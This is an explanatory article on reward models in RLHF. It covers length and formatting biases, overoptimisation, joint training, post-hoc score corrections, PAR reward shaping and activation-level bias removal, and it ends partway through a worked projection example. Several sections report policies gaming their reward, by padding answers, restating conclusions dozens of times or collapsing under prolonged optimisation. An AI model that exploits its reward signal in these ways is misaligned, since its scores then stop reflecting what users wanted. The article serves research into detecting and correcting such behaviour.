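# Training reward models jointly with policies, or correcting their biases afterwards

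## Why do a reward model's scores stop matching the quality of answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect human judgements and fit a second model, called the reward model, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and treat it mathematically as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training makes the policy more likely to produce answers with higher scores.

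A reward model's score approximates the quality of an answer, and the approximation tends to get worse over long training. Developers have two broad remedies. Joint training keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. Post-hoc correction removes a known bias, such as extra credit for length, from a finished reward model without training it further. Which remedy helps depends on where the error came from.

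### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An annotator then compares two answers to the same prompt $x$ and marks the better one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$.

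The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice much older than language models, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma$ squeezes any gap into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the $\phi$ that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

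$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference data. Only gaps enter this loss, so adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The loss also contains no information about why an annotator chose an answer. Any feature that helps to predict the choices lowers it, whether or not the annotator cared about that feature.

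Next comes the policy $\pi_\theta$, with its own parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. So if the reward model over-scores an answer by $\beta$, that answer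 becomes about 2.7 times too probable relative to its rivals. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight scoring error can therefore distort the policy's behaviour badly.

Real training only approximates this solution. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) sample answers from the policy, score them, make the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeat. The reward model therefore scores a different collection of answers from the one it was trained on.

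### Three sources of error

The labels may be biased. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that human raters often find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. AI judges, which supply the labels in some pipelines, also tend to favor length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, though the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out bias, because raters can agree by all responding to the same surface cues, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*.

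*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at only 60–75%. Random disagreement adds noise to the scores, which more data averages out, but more data does not remove a consistent bias towards long answers. This bias is also hard to prove, because a longer answer may really be more informative.

Even when the labels are sound, a reward model can go wrong by learning a shortcut, such as relying on an answer's length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences). The table shows the correlation between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

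| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same, after balancing the labels by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

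The labels favour long answers only mildly, while the scores follow length closely. To test whether this mild preference was the cause, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between score and length disappeared, although the WebGPT reward model then picked the right answer barely more often than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so an imbalance of length in the labels cannot be the whole explanation there. Their training records suggest that the reward models also rely on length because it is easier to learn than the rest of quality. The models stayed unsure about most examples, and their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

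Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated the shortcut more directly by having a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest roughly the same. People and reward models then chose between the versions. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The training labels were biased too. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Label bias and model shortcuts are separate causes, but in practice the shortcuts often amplify the label bias.

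The remaining source of error is that the policy moves to answers the reward model never saw. This can happen even when the labels are correct and the reward model appears accurate on its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. Suppose that longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model infers that longer is always better, and the policy then lengthens its answers past the point where this holds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in statistical terms, as an inconsistent estimate. If the reward model's parameters are estimated on the starting policy's answers, more of those answers would not bring the parameters to the right values for the updated policy.

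Length can thus enter through any of these routes, and a long-winded policy does not reveal which one was responsible.

### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores well even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

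Measuring this takes a great many human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

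$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta'$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$ above, is the rate at which the proxy fails. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$ the peak lies at $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$, so halving $\beta'$ doubles both the peak's distance and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta'$. Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training data, which is the error that joint training is meant to repair.

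The KL penalty had limited benefit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation reduced performance considerably.

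More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They reweighted or selected sampled answers and did not train a policy. The highest gold score they could reach with any amount of optimisation grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Their theory assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive data collection to future work. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a larger fixed dataset will solve the problem, but it doesn't show what fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers would do.

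Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the gold design. The gold model defines the truth, so its labels are unbiased by definition. If it scores long answers too highly, a policy that writes long answers will count as a success. Experiments of this type measure shortcuts and drift, but not the effect of annotators who favour length.

### A reward for length alone

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's benefit came from answer length by replacing the learned reward model with a score that was highest at a target length and fell off on either side. The target was between 120 and 250 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The last two rows of the table show that policies trained on this score did about as well as those trained on a learned reward.

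The judges in this comparison were simulated and may have favoured length themselves, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-trained policies also beat a baseline that took the longest of eight samples from the starting model, and did so with shorter answers. Without the KL penalty, the length-only win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers and away from padding. The result comes from small models and the open datasets of its time, but it shows that a win rate can rise a good deal while the reward model contributes almost nothing beyond a word count.

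### What the two remedies change

Post-hoc correction takes a finished reward model and removes a named bias by changing its scores or its internal activations, without retraining it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a general form for the version that works on scores. Let $f(x,y)$ measure the unwanted feature, such as length. Estimate on a sample of answers how strongly the scores depend on it, call that coefficient $g$, and subtract:

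$$r'(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - g\,f(x,y)$$

The coefficient reflects both the sample and the reward model, so the dependence may be different on the answers of a policy trained against $r'$.

Joint training is any method that updates the reward model during policy training, using the current policy's answers or probabilities. The most direct form is to sample answers from the current policy, label them, refit the reward model with them, and continue training.

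Another form reweights old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* refits the reward model on the original comparisons with importance weights, so that a comparison counts for more when the current policy is more likely than the original one to produce its answers. This needs no new labels, but it needs the original policy's probabilities for every answer. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that adapts the reward model to the policy's new answers without labelling them.

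The reward model can also be optimised through its effect on the policy. Every setting of $\phi$ leads to some best policy $\pi^*_\phi$. In the formulation that Zeng and colleagues present, the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss gives way to a gap in that policy's behaviour,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\phi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\phi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

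and fitting looks for the reward model whose resulting policy best accounts for the annotators' choices. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another.

The two remedies address partly different errors. Post-hoc correction can remove a bias that comes from the labels or from a shortcut, if someone has identified the feature involved. Joint training is meant to correct drift, and it doesn't require anyone to identify such features first. But if the same annotators label each new batch, their preference for long answers returns every time the reward model is refit.

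### Pairwise accuracy, and whose answers it uses

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%, and the proxy reward models of Coste and colleagues reached 60–75% on held-out pairs. But a crude method can also reach a respectable accuracy. Always picking the longer answer would score 63.1% on RLCD. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

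A fixed benchmark can also mislead because its answers usually come from other models, whereas training depends on the reward model's accuracy on on-policy answers, those sampled from the current policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models with high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation. Even a combined accuracy figure did not by itself predict how much the policy would improve. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on answers from different sources. All of them improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on other models' answers brought no improvement on the final task.

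Drift is not always harmful. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, so the reward never over-scored the policy's answers on average. The run was short, and its questions had an answer key against which all 25,600 samples could be checked. Open-ended answers have no key, so measuring on-policy accuracy for them requires paying for new labels.

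## How can length preference be subtracted from a finished reward model's scores?

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty. It subtracts $\alpha\,\ell(y)$ from each score, where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length in characters or tokens and $\alpha$ is a number the developer chooses in advance. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried a setting common in earlier work, $\alpha = 0.001$ per character, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 extra characters.

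One point is a heavy deduction for some reward models and a negligible one for others. Eurus-RM-7B, one of the public models that Huang and colleagues tested, gives scores that run into the hundreds, and the penalty left the correlation between its scores and length at 0.31. Another model, OffsetBias, had almost no length preference (a correlation of −0.04), and the same penalty gave it a preference for short answers (−0.30). Searching for a better $\alpha$ didn't help much. Of the ten values they tried, 0.001 was already the best on average, and some of the others badly damaged accuracy. The right value also depends on how much the answers differ in length, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each reward model and each task.

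### Estimating the bias from the scores themselves

Huang and colleagues propose to measure the length preference and subtract what they find. They treat each score as a sum of two parts:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

The first part, $q$, is the score the answer would get on its merits. The second, $b$, is a bonus or deduction that depends only on length. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, but comparing two answers requires only the difference in bias, $b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)$.

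The estimate of that difference rests on three assumptions. Independence means that answers of different lengths are equally good on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) \mid \ell(y_1)=\ell_1,\ \ell(y_2)=\ell_2\big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } \ell_1, \ell_2$$

Sufficient density means the dataset contains plenty of answers near every length of interest. Continuity means $b$ changes slowly, so answers of nearly the same length have nearly the same bias.

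Given these assumptions, the average score at a length reveals the bias at that length, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. Let $m(\ell)$ be the average score of all answers in the dataset, whatever their prompts, whose length is within a distance $d$ of $\ell$. The corrected margin between two answers is then

$$\hat\Delta = \big[r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big] - \big[m(\ell_1) - m(\ell_2)\big]$$

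The window $d$ is hard to choose because a narrow one may contain too few answers for a reliable average, while a wide one mixes answers with different biases. Huang and colleagues set $d$ by intuition to a quarter of the average length difference within pairs, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fell inside the window.

Their preferred version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression. To estimate the bias at a given length, the algorithm takes a fixed fraction of the dataset, made up of the answers closest to that length. It weights each answer by $(1 - u^3)^3$, where $u$ is its distance from that length divided by the distance of the farthest answer included. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge gets zero. The algorithm fits a straight line to the weighted points and uses the line's value at the given length as its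 estimate. It then repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line, so that a few odd scores distort the curve less. Because the fraction is fixed, each fit covers a wider range of lengths where answers are sparse. The procedure needs no human labels or further training, and takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 scored answers.

### When longer answers really are better

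Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and a small example shows the consequence. Suppose a reward model gives 1.8 to an answer of 1,000 characters and 2.5 to a rival of 2,500 characters. The short answer trails by 0.7. Suppose also that the average score is 1.0 among answers of about 1,000 characters and 2.2 among those of about 2,500. The short answer is 0.8 above the average for its length and the long one only 0.3 above, so the corrected margin is

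$$(1.8 - 2.5) - (1.0 - 2.2) = -0.7 + 1.2 = +0.5$$

and the short answer wins. (The fixed penalty would have deducted 1.5 points for the extra 1,500 characters and put the short answer ahead by 0.8, whatever the averages were.)

Now suppose that the longer answers in this dataset are truly 0.6 better on average, perhaps because the questions call for detail. The gap between the two averages has two components:

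$$m(\ell_1) - m(\ell_2) = \underbrace{\bar q(\ell_1) - \bar q(\ell_2)}_{-0.6} + \underbrace{b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)}_{-0.6} = -1.2$$

where $\bar q(\ell)$ is the average true quality at length $\ell$. Only 0.6 of the 1.2 is bias. The margin should be $-0.7 + 0.6 = -0.1$, and the long answer should win narrowly. The full correction subtracts the real advantage along with the false one and reverses a ranking that was right.

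The scores are identical in both cases, so scored data cannot show which one holds. Huang and colleagues recognise that independence may fail for some sets of prompts, for instance if every prompt asks for the shortest possible answer. They multiply the subtracted amount by a constant $\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma = 0.5$ would give the correct margin of −0.1, but to choose it the developer would already have to know that half of the gap was deserved. That knowledge has to come from outside the reward model, for example from human judgements of quality with length held fixed.

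### Three tests on answers already written

Huang and colleagues first tested whether correction makes reward models more accurate. They used 33 public Bradley-Terry reward models and RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's RewardBench score is its pairwise accuracy averaged over four subsets (ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). The length correlations below are absolute values averaged over the 33 models.

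| Huang and colleagues, RewardBench | Average gain (points) | Largest gain | Largest loss | Score–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 | 0.209 |
| Local average | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 | 0.039 |
| Local regression | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 | 0.023 |
| Fixed penalty and regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 | 0.023 |

Regression nearly eliminated the correlation with length, and it reversed fewer choices in models with a weaker length preference. Five of the 33 models lost accuracy, none by much more than a point. The method also worked with little data. A curve fitted to 5% of the benchmark, about 150 pairs, improved accuracy on those pairs about as much as a curve fitted to half the benchmark improved accuracy on that half.

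The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because RewardBench doesn't satisfy the independence assumption. The shorter answer is the better one in about 60% of its pairs and about 90% of the hard chat pairs. Any change that lowers the scores of long answers will therefore tend to raise accuracy, whether it removes a bias toward length or introduces one against it. This may be why the crude penalty comes within a point of the regression while leaving most of the correlation with length in place. It also explains why the largest average gain from regression, 3.14 points, came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which overcorrects and makes the scores favour short answers. On the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, whose labels mildly favour longer answers, the same correction would probably have lowered agreement with the labels, which would be a failure only if the annotators had good reason to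 prefer longer answers.

The next experiment used eight reward models with a marked length preference to rank 184 language models by their stored answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Each ranking could then be compared with existing ones. The researchers also measured how easily a language model could improve its ranking by changing its style. They prompted five models to answer normally, in great detail or concisely, and calculated how much the win rate varied across these styles. This measure, which they call gameability, was 21% to 38% for the eight reward models before correction and 9% to 12% after regression.

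Correction brought all eight reward models' rankings closer to that of AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as judge and adjusts for length. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of people who compare their answers. Rank correlation with its August 2024 ranking rose for six reward models and fell for two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822, but correlation with a version that its maintainers had adjusted for length rose for all eight.

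The fixed penalty did worse on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench. For one reward model, InternLM2-7B, it cut the correlation with AlpacaEval 2 from 0.893 to 0.718. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because paired answers differ more in length on AlpacaEval. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs do, so the same $\alpha$ leads to much larger deductions.

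The remaining experiment trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without scoring new answers during training. For about 60,000 prompts, the researchers took five answers from the policy's starting model, scored them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They did this for two starting models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's after adjusting for length. The average answer length in characters is in brackets.

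| Huang and colleagues, DPO | Before training | Raw scores | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

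Training on raw scores lengthened answers by 22% to 55%. Regression prevented most or all of this lengthening and raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points over raw scores. The fixed penalty achieved much of this gain. Training lowered the average score on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in every case, but correction reduced the loss. In the worst case, Gemma with GRM, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with raw scores and to 58.3 with regression. These benchmarks are a useful check on the win rate because they don't reward or punish style as a judge might. The length-controlled win rate discounts length by design, much as the correction does, so the two could agree even where extra detail was useful.

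The experiment used the corrected scores only once, to label answers that the starting model had already written. It did not test the most demanding use of a reward model, which is scoring new answers as the policy trains. The policy therefore had no chance to find the kinds of answer that the corrected scores overrated.

### Other features: formatting and prompt templates

The same regression works for any feature that a program can count. When Huang and colleagues used the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in place of length, the 33 reward models gained 1.86 points on average. When they corrected for both formatting and length, the average gain was 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from length alone. The two features tend to occur together, which the combined correction did not account for.

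Some biases are harder to express as a count. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe one in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any amount added to the scores of every answer to a prompt. If all the training answers to requests for an academic paper are academic papers, the reward model can attach such an amount to the format as well as to the request. An academic paper might then outscore a good summary even when the user asked for a summary. In one of their examples, a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) slightly above an advertisement (−3.15).

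Their remedy gives the reward model an additional output, which reads only the prompt and learns to predict the average score of its answers. During policy training, they subtract this prediction from each score. This takes the same amount from every answer to a prompt, so it can't change their order. It also doesn't affect the exact solution of the RLHF objective, because a constant for each prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Subtraction can make training less noisy, but any change in which format wins, such as the advertisement's move to first place in the example, must come from the extra term in the reward model's training loss, which pulls all scores for a prompt towards their average. The method is therefore only partly a post-hoc correction, and it can't isolate the effect of subtraction.

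It also lowered accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 89.7% to 74.0% on ordinary chat and from 41.9% to 34.4% on hard chat, though accuracy rose by about three points on safety and on reasoning. The resulting policy, based on Llama 2 7B, scored two points higher on a reading test and no higher on a broad test of knowledge. A version that also separated out length scored 3.67 out of 10 on a test of two-turn dialogues, against 3.09 for standard RLHF, but here too the reward model itself had changed.

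### Does a corrected score survive optimisation?

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe test, in which a policy trains for hundreds of steps against a frozen score with a known length bias. The score came from a critic rather than a conventional reward model. A critic is a second network that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. Li and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check, then froze it and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the reward. The policy and the critic both came from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

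This critic gave shorter answers higher scores, even among answers to the same problem that were all right or all wrong, where score correlated with length at −0.43. But longer answers were also more often wrong. From the shortest tenth of answers to the longest, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14 and the average score from 0.88 to 0.13. Length and correctness were therefore far from independent in these data. Subtracting the average score at each length would have removed a decline that mostly reflected lower accuracy.

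Li and colleagues could avoid this because they knew which answers were correct. They took 512 answers, divided them into ten groups by length, and measured how the score varied with length among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones separately. The average of the two patterns became the correction $b(\ell)$. The full rule then turned the corrected score $v - b(\ell)$ into a yes-or-no reward:

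$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\ell(y)) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ was set so that the share of rewarded answers matched the share of correct ones. The rule agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of the 512 answers. Even with labels, the correction did not fully remove the score's dependence on length. After correction, the score still fell with length among correct answers (a correlation of −0.26) and now rose with length among incorrect ones (+0.22). The chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one also fell, from 0.959 to 0.941.

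To test subtraction alone, Li and colleagues dropped the threshold and trained four policies directly on the score, with different amounts of correction, or debiasing strengths. Debiasing strength is how much the correction varies among eight answers to the same problem, relative to the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

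| Li and colleagues, no threshold | Training steps | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without correction, the policy shortened its answers. With the strongest correction, it lengthened them until 97% hit the limit of 5,120 tokens. This is unsurprising given the size of the adjustments. The strongest correction subtracted 0.108 from the scores of the shortest answers and added 0.129 to those of the longest, a difference of 0.237. The average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers was 0.256. The policy would therefore gain nearly as much from lengthening an answer as from turning a wrong answer into a right one, if it could do so without a matching fall in the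 raw score.

The run with the strongest correction also reached the highest accuracy of any run, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on the true answers, but it then finished with the lowest accuracy. A single peak is noisy with 30 problems and eight attempts at each. After Li and colleagues adjusted for the luck of picking the best of many evaluations, the run was still ahead, at 25.7% against 21.4–22.7% for the runs with a threshold. So the corrected score contained useful information, but the policy did not keep its gains. The runs also differed in duration, so their changes in answer length are not strictly comparable. The 16% run, whose answers stayed closest to their original length, improved little and lost little, and no setting produced a large, lasting gain.

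Ordinary monitoring would have missed the cause of the decline. In the 56% run, the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate, and the randomness of the policy's choices barely changed. But the number of times an answer stated its conclusion rose from about 2 to 68. This count followed the fall in accuracy much more closely than length did (correlations of −0.87 and −0.51), although length was the feature being corrected.

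The threshold stopped the drift. Once an answer clears $\tau$, a higher score brings no more reward, so the policy gains little by adding or removing text. With the full rule, three runs of 310 to 378 steps kept average length within 13% of its starting value, even though the rule's debiasing strength was 91%, higher than in any run without a threshold. In a run with a threshold but no length correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy drifted down by 4 points. Stability required both parts, and combining them meant giving up the high peak. After 300 steps, one policy trained with the full rule averaged 41.1% on four test sets, against 41.8% for a policy trained on the true answers and 40.0% for the starting policy.

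Even this rule gradually became too lenient. The share of answers it rewarded exceeded the share that was correct by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. The critic still ranked answers as well as before, but the best threshold had shifted as the policy changed. The length correction also depended on the training conditions. When Li and colleagues lowered the token limit from 5,120 to 4,096 and refitted the correction, it removed only part of the bias, and they had to multiply it by 1.7 to remove the rest.

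The results come from one small model family and one subject, mathematics, which is a favourable case because its answers are right or wrong. Li and colleagues used that distinction to separate bias from merit and to set the threshold, but it isn't available for essays or advice.

### Limiting how much a high score can earn

For open-ended answers, a developer can flatten high scores gradually instead of cutting them off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward, or PAR. It compares the score of the policy's answer with the scores of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt, written by the starting model:

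$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats a reference answer, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. A given improvement in score raises the reward most early in training, when the policy's answers score about the same as the references. Raising the lead over a reference from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. One reference answer worked about as well as ten.

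Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset. With ordinary rewards, the policy collapsed. By the end of training, its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 0.1%, and its answers had more than doubled in length. With PAR, the win rate was 70.8% and the answers were about a third longer. But when the researchers compared the best checkpoint from each run, the win rates were similar, at 70.5% with ordinary rewards and 69.4% with PAR. PAR's benefit was that it kept a good policy from deteriorating, which gives developers more time to stop training.

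PAR can't show what happens to length bias in particular. Its formula doesn't include length, and because the sigmoid is increasing, it preserves the order of all answers to a prompt and so leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, PAR does too, though by a smaller margin when both scores are high. Training also included a separate penalty of 0.01 for each token beyond 300, applied before the reshaping, so the moderate answer lengths can't be attributed to PAR alone. Fu and colleagues expect a policy to exploit the reward model if training continues long enough.

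## Can a bias be removed inside the reward model, and which biases resist?

Corrections to the finished score need a feature that a program can count, such as characters or headings. Hedging, flattery and writing style are harder to count, but a reward model may still represent them internally. The network first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the final activation, which a last layer called the reward head converts into the score. Researchers often find that a property of a text corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so texts with more of the property lie further along it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove such directions from trained reward models, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping.

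### Finding a direction and taking it out

The method starts with two sets of answers that differ in the unwanted feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For hedging, one set begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other states the same answers flatly. The reward model reads every answer, and the researchers record the final activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token. They average the activations of each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

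$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

To correct the score of a new answer, they measure how far its activation extends along $\mathbf{p}$ and subtract that component:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in most of the experiments, $\mathbf{h}'$ has no component along $\mathbf{p}$. The unchanged reward head then scores $\mathbf{h}'$. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the bias directions perpendicular to each other so that they don't subtract any component twice.

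Real activations have many dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a verbose answer has the activation $(2, 1)$, the bias direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the reward head multiplies the two numbers by the weights $(1, 0.5)$ and adds them. The original score is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. The activation extends $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ units along the bias direction, so the projection gives

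$$(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

and the new score is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$.

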